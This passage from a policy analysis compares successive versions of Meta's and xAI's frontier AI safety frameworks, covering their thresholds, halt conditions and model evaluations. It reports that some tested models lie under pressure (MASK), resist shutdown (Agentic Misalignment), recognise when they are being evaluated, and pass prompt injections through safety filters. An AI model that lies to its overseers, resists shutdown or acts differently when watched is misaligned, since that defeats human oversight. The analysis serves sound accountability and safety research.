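The first cyber outcome shows how the rest of the method works. The catastrophe is an automated break-in at a large company that follows best practice, with all its software patched and a second check on every login. Meta then writes a threat scenario, which describes how someone might use a model to cause the catastrophe. In this scenario, the model runs the whole operation, from entering the network to stealing the company's secrets or holding it to ransom, either quickly or for much less than criminals charge. To do that,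 it would need to be as reliable as a professional at solving hard "capture the flag" exercises, in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text.

Meta tests an early version of the model for this ability. If the model falls short, Meta continues training and typically repeats the tests near the end. If it does well, Meta investigates further, perhaps with an uplift study, which compares people with and without the model. Meta rates a model moderate if it gives no significant help with the scenario, and may release it. Meta rates a model high if it helps significantly but could not make the scenario happen. It restricts a high-risk model to a core research team and does not release it, while working on mitigations to bring the risk down to moderate.

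Meta rates a model critical if it would "uniquely enable" the scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Meta then pauses development, limits access to a few experts, and looks for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds the barrier to the framework as a new scenario and tests the model again, and the rating can drop to high. If it finds none, it does not resume development until it has adequate mitigations.

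There is a decent argument for looking for more barriers, since breaking into a network is only part of causing a disaster. But Meta would be changing its threshold after a model had crossed it, when the company would have the most to lose by stopping. Under the Seoul text, companies were supposed to set their thresholds in advance.

Meta also set no numerical thresholds. It wrote that the science of evaluation could not yet support fixed figures, so experts would deliberate and senior managers would approve the final judgement on uplift. It withheld details of the scenarios because it wanted to work out how to balance transparency and security. That is a good reason to withhold details about weapons, but a poor one to omit a threshold score for hacking exercises, since the score would teach an attacker nothing. Magic had already published a numerical trigger based on a coding test.

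### What "uniquely enable" excluded

Meta defined a uniquely enabling model as an "essential controlling factor" without which the scenario would not occur, and the definition refers to "this particular model". Suppose two companies each have a model that can break into a well-defended network unaided. An attacker could use either, so neither is essential, and on a literal reading neither is critical. The test also excludes a model that makes an attack ten times cheaper if a skilled team could have carried it out without the model. The Center for AI Policy complained in 2025 that the word "uniquely" was unclear and narrowed the thresholds.

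The high rating covered some of these cases because it required only significant uplift. But Meta's definition of an uplift study lets the comparison group use existing AI models, so a dangerous model from a rival would make this threshold harder to reach too. Amazon's framework had the same weakness.

The reference to the planned deployment narrowed the critical rating further. A model that would be rated critical if Meta released its weights might be rated only high if Meta ran it inside a supervised product. This makes sense as a rule about deployment but is much weaker as a rule about development, because someone who stole the weights would not be bound by Meta's plans for them.

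Meta's first framework covered only misuse, which the Center for AI Policy found strange given that experts expected 2025 to be a year of AI agents. The criticism looks fair when the framework is compared with other companies' documents. By the end of 2025, METR listed nine frameworks with capability thresholds, and only Meta's and G42's covered neither automated AI research nor loss of control. Meta had said its focus avoided spreading effort over theoretical risks that its technology might never present. The framework mentions deception and automated research only as things that might distort a test or make a misused model stronger.

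### Open weights

Meta built its reputation in AI on the Llama models, whose weights anyone could download. TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky* contrasted the first framework with Mark Zuckerberg's stated aim of making artificial general intelligence openly available. In the framework, Meta said it intended to keep releasing models openly and argued that openness lets outsiders check a model's risks.

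That argument has force, but Meta cannot recall an open model's weights once people have copied them, and a user can train away the refusals. The first framework's examples of mitigations were fine-tuning, filters against misuse, blocks on certain countries and customers, and staged release. Filters do little if users run the software themselves and can leave them out, so for an open model the rating before release is nearly the whole defence. Meta promised to test models with the release plan in mind, including tools that attackers might add, but it did not promise to test what a model could do after hostile retraining.

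Version 2 closes that gap. For an open release, Meta now assumes that adversaries can change the model by training it further. Before releasing weights, it will train the model in the dangerous subjects to estimate the most it could do. If Meta opens a model it had kept closed, it will update its published risk assessment. These requirements are serious and resemble Anthropic's assumption that attackers may have the weights.

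By then Meta had become more cautious about openness. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would require Meta to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Fortune (2025) reported. Version 2 lists model weights among the things Meta may share, but drops the sentence about continuing to release models openly. Meta made Muse Spark available only in its assistant, Meta AI.

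Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, while Zuckerberg campaigned for American open-source models to lead the world (Fortune, 2026). Glimmer is a lightweight model that can run on a personal computer, according to WDBO, and Meta separately offered developers access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. A model that small probably falls outside version 2's definition of frontier AI. If so, Meta has not yet applied its new open-release rules to a model that could cause the harms those rules address.

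### The second version, clause by clause

| Clause | Version 1.1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that exceed the most advanced models ("match or exceed" in the section on scope) | Those likely to surpass Meta's existing models or the most advanced models in a risk domain, those likely to equal a model already found dangerous, and those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations |
| Risk domains | Cyber; chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |
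| Baseline for "net new" harm | Existing tools and resources | Existing tools and resources, without general-purpose AI |
| High | Significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| Response to high | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Critical | Would uniquely enable a scenario, with no mitigation available in the planned deployment | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one with no mitigation available |
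| Response to critical | "Stop development" | "Develop with mitigations" |
| Decision on release | A leadership team | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk |
| Documents promised | Model cards and research papers | Preparedness reports and a model specification |

Several of these changes make the framework stricter. Under version 2, Meta can no longer avoid an assessment by trailing the leaders, because it has to assess a model that merely surpasses its own last one in a dangerous subject. "Substantially contribute" means being a material factor in the outcome, which is a much lower bar than being essential to it. The four criteria are the same as before except for the new baseline, which stops other companies' chatbots from making a harm look old. (Meta did not carry this through. Its definition of an uplift study still gives the comparison group existing AI models.)

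The first cyber outcome is also broader. It now covers targets with only typical security for their kind, and the model has to contribute substantially to the break-in rather than carry out all of it. However, the attack must cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

Meta now publishes figures for this cybersecurity outcome. It gives a model simple hacking exercises and counts an exercise as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. A model that scores below 75% in every category is rated moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, it is provisionally rated high, and Meta will not deploy it until harder tests are complete. The high rating is confirmed if, for example, the model can take over a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms. Publishing these figures addresses much of the complaint about undisclosed thresholds,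 at least in cybersecurity. Meta still withholds the detailed steps of each scenario, and the biological thresholds still depend largely on expert judgement.

Meta used a different method for loss of control. It defines the term as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system that could have significant effects, and cannot feasibly regain that power. Because it found the resulting disasters too hard to list, Meta named two kinds of control whose failure it would treat as the catastrophic outcome: the ability to judge a model's safety before deployment, and the ability to monitor it in use. It assumes that serious harm would eventually follow such a failure.

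Meta tests for loss of control in two stages. The first checks for basic abilities, such as completing software tasks that take a professional two hours, deliberately changing its performance on a test when prompted to, or pursuing a side task without neglecting the main one. A model with any of these abilities moves on to harder tests, which check whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer at Meta or evade a monitor. Meta also looks for signs that AI progress as a whole is accelerating, such as models repeatedly mastering new benchmarks within six months of publication. It lists the gradual erosion of human oversight and a model copying itself out of Meta's reach as emerging risks, but has not yet set thresholds for them.

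The promised preparedness reports are the largest gain for outsiders. Meta promises to publish one for each frontier model it releases, open or closed, with the risk rating before mitigation, the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for deployment. It may redact trade secrets. Meta will send reports on risks from models it uses only internally to the authorities "as appropriate", but it does not promise to publish them. The model specification, for which Meta set no date, will describe how Meta intends its models to behave, including whether they accept being shut down, and Meta will measure in later reports how well they comply.

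Version 2 is clearer than its predecessor about who is responsible, but it concentrates power. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign a model's rating, and either may approve its deployment, though another passage requires the chief AI officer's approval. Both also receive complaints from employees who believe that Meta has broken the framework. The board oversees compliance in general, but version 2 gives it no power to block or reverse a deployment. OpenAI's 2023 framework at least let the board overrule the chief executive. Meta says that an internal governance team reviews its risk management and that every launch must go through a risk review. These are useful checks on the product teams but not on the chief AI officer.

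### What became of the halt condition

Under version 1.1, Meta would "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. Version 2 removes those words from the sentence, and Meta promises only to apply the measures in its table of thresholds. For a critical model, the table allows development to proceed "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels". In a later, firmer passage, Meta says it will continue only if it has finished its assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

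The 2026 rewrite still has a halt condition of sorts, because Meta promises to continue only if a condition is met, which implies stopping if it isn't. Meta even explains that locking down the weights of a critical model is incompatible with active development, which requires many people to work with the model. The trigger is also wider, since a model can now be critical because of what might happen during training, such as theft or misuse by staff. On this reading, Meta would have to halt in more situations than before.

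I would not put much weight on that reading, because Meta removed the definite actions in version 1.1, which were a pause during the investigation and access limited to a small number of experts. "Acceptable levels" is undefined, and anyone who wanted to hold Meta to a halt would have to infer that commitment from the word "only".

The security promise for critical models also keeps the exception for feasibility and cost that Tyler Johnston criticised in 2025. Neither version makes this exception for high-risk models, so Meta has this excuse only for the most dangerous models.

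Meta disclosed in its change log that "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations", as the Seoul text requires, but did not give its reasons. The Seoul text requires those too, and Meta promises in version 2 to justify each modification. On launch day, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented the new framework as more rigorous and did not mention the change.

### Muse Spark and its successors

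Muse Spark was the first model Meta assessed under version 2. Fortune (2026) covered the launch on 8 April. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, though Meta had summarised its findings at the launch. The framework requires only that such reports be "timely".

Meta rated Muse Spark high risk before mitigation because it could not rule out that the model would materially help someone carry out one of Meta's chemical or biological scenarios. It then added refusals, detection of persistent misuse and long-term monitoring of suspicious users, and judged the remaining risk moderate or lower. Version 1.1 of the framework also called for reducing a high risk to moderate, but it stated elsewhere that Meta would not release a high-risk model externally. Version 2 clarified that Meta could release such a model after reducing the risk, at the time Meta needed to rely on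 that rule for Muse Spark.

The deployed system refused or safely answered 98.0% of the prompts in BioTIER, a test that includes information useful for biological weapons. Version 2's example standard is 80%, or 40% when testers use typical methods of getting around refusals. The 40% standard is low, since a system could meet it while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the prompts. Meta calls both standards illustrative and says it may raise them for riskier models.

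The example limits for loss of control are also lenient. One is a score of at least 40% on MASK, which measures whether a model says things it does not believe when pressed. Muse Spark scored 89.1, and even the weakest of the three rival models in Meta's comparison, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 44.1. The other is a score of at most 50% on Agentic Misalignment, which tests for behaviour such as resisting shutdown. Muse Spark scored 47.7, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Meta published this limit on the day it launched Muse Spark, and probably knew roughly how the model scored.

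Apollo Research, which tested Muse Spark independently, found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen, meaning that the model often recognised it was being tested. The finding bears directly on a scenario in version 2, in which a model's behaviour in tests fails to predict its behaviour in use. In its follow-up, Meta found effects on behaviour in three of twenty evaluations, none of them about dangerous abilities. It candidly acknowledged that it could not rule out a model sophisticated enough to make the whole evaluation look credible. Meta's decision to publish Apollo's finding is good evidence that the reports are more than publicity.

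Meta also reported on a reasoning variant, Muse Spark Contemplating, which did slightly worse than the original on MASK (82.5) and BioTIER (95.4) but still scored well above the example standards on both.

In July 2026 Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, this time to outside developers as well. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) shows that the score on Agentic Misalignment fell from 47.7 to 1.1. More worryingly, the single-attempt success rate on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, rose from 65.4% to 92.9%, and Meta could no longer rule out a high cyber rating before mitigation. The model scored only 0.5% on CyScenarioBench, a harder test on which GPT-5.5 scored 26.0%. Meta still treated it as high and added safeguards for developer access, which is how a cautious threshold should work. It gave the model to a small group of outside users first.

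Muse Spark 1.3 followed on 2 September, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Under version 2, such an update needs a new preparedness report if it involves substantially more computing power, crosses a risk threshold or materially increases the model's abilities in the dangerous subjects.

Later that month Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He was implying at the time that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had an interest in showing that companies could restrain themselves. The delay may well have been genuine, but his statement is weak evidence that the framework caused it. A preparedness report that identified the risk and the safeguard Meta was waiting for would be much stronger.

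## xAI's framework, from the February 2025 draft to its later models

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the Grok models and offers them to the public on X, his social network. It published four versions of its safety framework between February 2025 and June 2026. The first was a draft with blanks where the limits should have been. The second set a limit on how often a model may lie in a test, and within a week xAI released a model that exceeded it. xAI kept the limit in the third version, which it wrote for a Californian law, and removed all numerical limits in the fourth.

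### The February 2025 draft

The copy of the draft on METR's list is dated 20 February 2025, but an almost identical copy by xAI (2025) has 10 February in its file name, so xAI probably published a draft on the day of the Paris deadline. The two copies differ mainly in one exemption. In both, Grok may answer dangerous requests from vetted users such as safety auditors. In the 20 February copy, xAI (2025) also exempts requests for information that is easy to find, such as by searching the internet. This exemption is sensible for a single fact, but much of the work of making a weapon is gathering scattered facts. xAI warned in August that AI could automate this "knowledge compilation".

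The eight-page draft covers malicious use and loss of control. For both, xAI planned to choose benchmarks, which are standard scored tests, and set a limit on each. It proposed six benchmarks for malicious use.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Example limit | Score given for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical problems in a virology laboratory | 15% | Expert virologists 22.1%, best AI model 35.4% |
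| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous knowledge of biology | 65% | GPT-4 82.2% |
| ProtocolQA | Repairing faulty laboratory protocols (multiple choice) | 50% | Human experts 79% |
| BioLP-bench | Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols (open answers) | 20% | Average expert 38.4% |
| Cybench | Forty hacking exercises | 30% | Leading AI model 35% |
| WMDP-Cyber | Hazardous knowledge of cybersecurity | 50% | GPT-4 55.3% |

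These limits are only examples. xAI wrote "X%" in place of each limit, followed by the example in brackets, and left the choice of benchmarks and limits to a later version. OpenAI's 2023 scorecard had similar blanks, but OpenAI at least described its risk levels in words.

The example limits are also puzzling because they are lower than every AI model score the draft gives for comparison. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had already exceeded both WMDP limits. A company with competitive models could meet such limits only by testing them with safeguards on, so that they refused the dangerous questions or had unlearned the answers. xAI did not specify how it would test, and for the tests in its later model cards (the reports that accompany its models), it mostly removed the safeguards first.

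For loss of control, xAI proposed MASK, the honesty test that Meta later used for Muse Spark, with a lying rate of 50% as the example limit. (Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, is a co-author of both MASK and the virology test.) xAI also proposed measuring a model's values by checking how closely its preferences among outcomes correlate with the power each outcome would give it. For coercive power, the example limit was a correlation below zero, which would mean that the model tends to prefer outcomes that give it less coercive power. Other limits covered the model's preference for spreading AIs like itself and its resistance to changes in its values. These measures address loss of control more directly than MASK does, though xAI admitted that its plans were "not yet fully developed".

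The draft applied only to "future models not currently in development". xAI later disclosed roughly when it began training each of its models. It began training Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1 in about September 2024, before the draft. The first listed model that it began training after the draft was Grok 4.1, in about May 2025, and xAI replaced the draft before releasing that model. The draft therefore seems never to have applied to any model xAI released.

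### The missed date and Grok 4

xAI promised an updated version within three months, which meant by 10 May 2025. The date passed without one, as the Midas Project pointed out, according to Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025). The article also criticised the draft for not explaining how xAI would identify and apply mitigations. That is slightly harsh, because xAI did list refusal training, filters, and a technique that interrupts a model when its internal activity points to a hazardous answer. But it listed them as measures it "may potentially utilize", so the draft did not commit xAI to any of them.

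In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted the omission with Musk's description of AI as more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The omission did not violate xAI's draft framework, which excluded Grok 4. The Seoul text did not explicitly require a report for each model either, but it did require companies to be publicly transparent about how they carried out their commitments, and xAI had published nothing about how it did so for Grok 4, its new flagship model.

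xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, more than a month after Nolan's article. It was the company's first. The results show why the delay mattered. Grok 4 scored 60% on the virology test, where human experts averaged 22%, and 47% on BioLP-bench, where they averaged 38%, as xAI recorded in a comparison in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). xAI cautioned that such baselines probably understate what specialists can do in their own field. Even so, in the weeks before the card appeared, the public had no report on what Grok 4 could do in a virology laboratory or on how well its safeguards worked.

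### The Risk Management Framework of August 2025

xAI (2025) published the *Risk Management Framework* on the same day as the Grok 4 card, more than three months after the date it had set itself. The framework covers the same two risks as the draft, but it also applies to models already on sale. xAI sorts what it measures into three groups: how easily people can misuse a model, harmful tendencies such as deceiving users, and skills that serve both peaceful and hostile ends.

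The most developed part covers biological and chemical weapons. With help from outside bodies, including RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, xAI identified five steps a weapons maker would have to complete: planning, getting round supply controls, obtaining the materials, understanding how to alter a pathogen's traits, and carrying out the laboratory methods. AI-powered filters check conversations for these subjects and respond to them with a short refusal. The approach is sound because someone who needs help with several steps has to get past the filters several times.

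xAI had less to offer on other weapons. It argued that strict controls on nuclear material would prevent people from acting on anything Grok told them about nuclear weapons. On cyberattacks, it reported that outside assessors had found its models below the level of a human professional, so it relied on its basic policy of refusing requests with clear criminal intent.

The framework also focuses on requests that carry a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. The draft had the same figures. They describe the requests xAI worries about most, but they are not the kind of risk threshold the Seoul text asks for, because no test can tell whether a model has crossed them.

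The testable limits are the two "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on an internal test that xAI built with SecureBio. It must also be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK benchmark. xAI kept only the MASK limit from the eleven example limits in the draft. It dropped the measures of power-seeking and planned to add further limits later.

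xAI still lists the virology test, WMDP, BioLP-bench and Cybench, but without limits. Under the August framework, unlike those of the three leading companies, no result on a test of ability requires the company to do anything. xAI writes only that the safeguards it needs "may depend" on such results. Its standard of security is likewise the same for every model, namely protection against theft by a motivated attacker who does not work for a state.

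Limits on behaviour are defensible because frontier models had already far exceeded the example limits on ability, and a company can still control how often its product answers a dangerous question. But these limits cover only the product with its safeguards on, so they offer no protection if someone steals the model's weights.

**Who decides.** The framework names no person or committee with the power to approve or block a release, although the Seoul commitments include assigning roles and responsibilities. It refers to "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks. In the draft, xAI planned to have one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyber and loss of control, but the August text doesn't specify which areas the owners cover.

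xAI also weakened several promises between the draft and the August version. In February it "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat. In August it "may notify" them if it decides that doing so is warranted. The promise to shut down a system whose continued running would make a catastrophe more likely also changed from "would" to "may". There was no halt condition for development in either version. The draft had stated that safeguards are adequate only if a model's scores are within the stated limits, but that sentence is missing from the August text. Both versions allow for cases in which the expected benefits of a release outweigh the risk that a benchmark reveals. xAI tightened the example it gave of such a case. In February it could imagine releasing a model with a high risk of cyber misuse generally, if the model helped defenders more than attackers, and in August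 only to certain trusted parties.

xAI also presents Grok's presence on X as a safeguard, since anyone can see its public replies and complain. This probably helps with false or offensive answers. It does little about someone who asks for help with a pathogen in private, and xAI acknowledges in the same document that private use limits what outsiders can report.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post published on the forum LessWrong soon after the framework, complained that xAI had not disclosed whether it met the 1-in-20 limit. The nearest figures came in November with Grok 4.1. On an internal set of restricted questions, xAI's filter missed 3% of those about biology and none of those about chemistry. When the questions included a prompt injection, which is text written to manipulate the system, it missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry questions. If the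 limit applies to the filter alone, the filter met it on the direct questions but far exceeded it on those with prompt injections. xAI did not specify whether its limit covered attacks. Grok may also refuse questions that the filter misses, so the rate at which it actually answered could have been lower.

### Grok Code Fast 1 and the limit on lying

As xAI describes it, MASK consists of 1,000 questions and works in three steps. Testers first record the model's answer in a scenario that gives it a reason to lie. They then ask about the same matter without that pressure to find out what the model believes. Finally, they compare the answer with the belief. For example, a scenario might make the model a carmaker's spokesman and have a journalist ask whether the brakes are safe. If the model tells the journalist the brakes are fine but consistently states elsewhere that they are faulty, it has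 lied.

xAI's dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. An evasive answer doesn't count as a lie, nor does a false one on a matter where the model has no consistent belief. A model with few consistent beliefs can therefore score well without being honest.

The next table shows the scores of the models xAI released in the months after it set the limit, with Grok 4 for comparison. The figures for Grok 4 Fast come from *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a Microsoft page for its cloud customers, and the rest come from xAI's model cards.

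| Model | Date of model card | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | Between August and November 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | Between August and November 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 17 November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 17 November 2025 | 46% | Yes |

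xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) came out six days after the framework. It covers a model for programmers that can read and edit files and run commands. xAI ran MASK on the final version of the model before releasing it. The card does not mention the framework or its limit.

xAI acknowledged that the rate was higher than Grok 4's, and suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, since it taught the model to answer every query without a clear intent to do something prohibited. It then argued that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns", because the model was for coding and xAI did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant.

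This defence has some merit. xAI ran the test through a plain programming interface, without the software that normally surrounds a coding agent, and a model that will lie for an imaginary carmaker may still report accurately on whether a program works. But as the LessWrong post pointed out, the framework's limit has no exception for coding models. xAI also said in the same card that it ran nearly all of Grok 4's safety tests on Grok Code Fast 1 because people could use it as a general-purpose chat model.

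Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, answered that the exception is backwards, because the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own than when it only chats. This is persuasive, since a person who delegates an hour of programming to an agent relies on its account of what it did, so a dishonest agent can cause trouble that a dishonest chatbot cannot. xAI later tested for this, reporting in July 2026 on an internal benchmark that compares what a coding agent claims to have done with the actual state of its files. A similar result for Grok Code Fast 1 would have been a much better defence than the one xAI offered.

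xAI could also have relied on the clause about benefits outweighing the risk on a benchmark, which covers particular types of release. It did not do so in the card, and made no argument about benefits. Nor did it add an exception for coding models afterwards. When it revised the framework in December, it repeated the MASK limit in the same words. It is therefore hard to believe that xAI had never meant the limit to cover such a model. On a plain reading, xAI broke its own rule within a week of publishing it. It also broke the Seoul promise to deploy a model only if the remaining risk is below the company's threshold.

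Grok 4 Fast may be a second case. According to Microsoft, the model lied on 63% of the questions when reasoning was switched off. Microsoft recommends on its page turning reasoning on and instructing the model to be honest, which leaves customers to keep the model within xAI's limit.

### What a score on MASK can show

Because xAI set a numerical limit, anyone can see that its score of 71.9 was above the 50 allowed. With wording such as Microsoft's "meaningful" help, outsiders can only argue about whether a model has crossed the limit. xAI deserves some credit for setting a clear limit and then publishing a score that exceeded it.

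Passing is much weaker evidence. Grok 4.1 Thinking passed at 49%, lying on roughly 490 of 1,000 questions. If the questions are a random sample of possible ones, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so another set of 1,000 could easily have put the model above 50%. xAI did not explain why it chose 50%, although under the Seoul commitments companies should explain how they set their thresholds. The number first appeared in the draft as an example. xAI published the limit on the same day as Grok 4's score of 43%, which was comfortably below it.

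Grok 4.1 also did worse than Grok 4, though it stayed within the framework's rules. It lied more often than Grok 4, by 6 percentage points in one configuration and 3 in the other, even though xAI reported that honesty training had reduced its rate of lying, presumably compared with the same model before that training. Its rate of sycophancy, meaning here how often it agreed with a user's wrong answer, was 19% or 23% depending on the configuration, up from 7% for Grok 4. The framework lists sycophancy as a tendency that can increase the risk of losing control, but sets no limit on it.

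The LessWrong critique, which its author reposted as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, makes a more basic objection, that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". People who worry about losing control of AI mostly fear a model that deceives its developers in pursuit of its own aims. MASK measures whether a model will say something false because the situation gives it a reason to. A model could readily do this without any aims of its own, and a scheming model could pass by being honest whenever the stakes were low. The critique is right that a low score is little evidence of safety, but "almost nothing" goes a little too far, since oversight depends on models reporting truthfully and a high score is a reason to look closer. A week after the post appeared, xAI had not replied.

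Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as xAI warned in the framework. Training can make this problem worse. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026), another AI model judges how severe Grok's bad behaviour is during training, and xAI reduces the reward accordingly. Some of this training uses settings built to provoke bad behaviour. It may well make the model more honest, but it may also teach the model to recognise such settings, and a similar test could not show which had happened.

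### The versions of December 2025 and June 2026

In its third version, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, last updated on 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) set out to comply with California's SB 53, a law that requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Most of the text is the August version under a new name. (A stray footnote and page number from the August document even appear in the middle of a sentence about laboratory protocols.)

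xAI replaced its severity line with the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition covers a model that evades its developer's control as well as one that helps with weapons, whereas the old line had concerned only malicious use. Risk owners now have to carry out periodic audits. xAI also reviews benchmark results and the effectiveness of safeguards before deployment, and checks for risks such as evading oversight before it uses a model widely inside the company.

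xAI (2026) rewrote far more of the framework for the fourth version, which took effect on 30 June 2026. The terms in the new text come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The table compares all four versions.

| Clause | February 2025 draft | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those not yet in development | Current and future | Current and future | Current and future |
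| Severity line | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion | The same | More than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or $1 billion | No figure |
| Limit on weapons questions | None on answers, only examples for test scores | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 | The same | No figure |
| Limit on dishonesty | "X%", for example 50% | Below 50% on MASK | The same | No figure, and no mention of MASK |
| Condition for deployment | Scores within limits, unless benefits outweigh risk | Two limits, unless benefits outweigh risk | The same | Risk "acceptable" |
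| Condition for development | None | None | None | Risk "acceptable" |
| Who is responsible | Risk owners for three areas | Risk owners | Risk owners, who also audit | Risk owners and unnamed "governance structures" |

The June version contains xAI's first real halt condition. xAI will proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a margin of safety. This is close to the promise in paragraph IV of the Seoul text. No earlier version matched that promise on development. xAI also dropped the clause about benefits outweighing risks. It promises a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year, and it now takes account of attackers who work for states in its security goals.

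But xAI no longer defines what it would find unacceptable. It refers to "risk tiers" for each category of risk but doesn't define them or name the benchmarks it will use. Meta's second framework has the same weakness. Without a threshold, it is nearly impossible for outsiders to check whether a halt condition has been met. xAI's August 2025 version set a clear threshold, but the company did not treat it as binding.

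Some of the new text is also thin. xAI lists harmful manipulation as one of four main risks, along with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but describes specific safeguards only for the other three. The governance section is one short paragraph. Earlier versions let employees report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation, and listed kinds of information that xAI might publish. The new version omits both passages, and xAI promises only to document the results of its assessments.

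### Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7

By the summer of 2026 xAI was trading as SpaceXAI. Its model cards had become much longer, though most of the added material was about the models' capabilities. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), of 14 July, describes the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry with hostile uses as "solid but sub-threshold". xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), first issued on 12 August, states that the company's framework "defines the capability thresholds" and that Grok 4.6 scores below them. Neither card's biology section gives a figure for these thresholds.

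The June framework has no such limits either, and the December version had limits only for restricted questions and MASK. Of the four versions, only the 2025 draft has limits for tests of dangerous knowledge, and it gives them as examples, 15% on the virology test and 65% on WMDP-Bio. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% and 90.0% on those tests. These scores don't prove a breach, because xAI never adopted the examples and may have meant them for a model with its safeguards on. But without adopted limits for these tests, readers have to take the words "below the thresholds" on trust.

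The testing conditions are also unclear. In the Grok 4.5 card, xAI reports a score of 90.9% on WMDP's biology questions and says it ran the test with the released model's safeguards. The Grok 4.6 card repeats that score in a section where xAI says it tested without safeguards unless otherwise noted. If the first description is right, the safeguards did little to stop Grok 4.5 from answering multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology.

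The refusal figures are better. Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous request in xAI's internal sets on biological and chemical weapons, while Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% and 96.7% respectively. Both models would have met the old limit of 1 answer per 20 requests on these sets, though xAI does not mention that limit. xAI also gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 for cyber testing, and reports that they confirmed its findings.

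Grok 4.5 lied on 0.67% of the honesty test's questions and Grok 4.6 on 1.90%, compared with 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking. But xAI had changed the test. It now uses "MASK-Rectified", which does not count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and knows it. xAI had already used a modified version of MASK for Grok 4.20 in April, when the framework in force still set its limit on MASK itself. It also corrected the Grok 4.6 result five days after first issuing the card.

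The change is defensible, because a model that plays the carmaker's spokesman on request is arguably acting rather than lying. If most of the lies on the original test were of this kind, then the 71.9% for Grok Code Fast 1 overstated the danger, and the rule xAI broke was badly designed. But the grader has to decide when role-play is obvious, and a generous one could excuse almost anything said under pressure. The Grok 4.6 card has no score under the original grading, so readers can't tell how much of the fall came from more honest models and how much from the new grading.

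Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* also lists Grok 4.7, which it describes as a model for coding and knowledge work that keeps going longer on difficult tasks. In August 2025 xAI could treat a coding model as a special case, separate from its general assistants. A year later its most capable models were coding agents, so the same argument would exempt them. Unless xAI has restored its numerical limits since June, there is no published figure to compare any Grok 4.7 results against.

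## Zhipu, Mistral and the other signatories without a framework

Six signatories had published no safety framework when the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025: Zhipu, Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute, MiniMax and 01.AI. METR's total did not rise between March and December of that year, so all six still had none ten months after the deadline. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, lists Zhipu and Mistral as signatories without a published framework, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Zhipu confirmed the finding in its answers to the institute's survey.

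### Inflection, the late joiners, IBM and Samsung

The six have little in common, though they include all three Chinese signatories.

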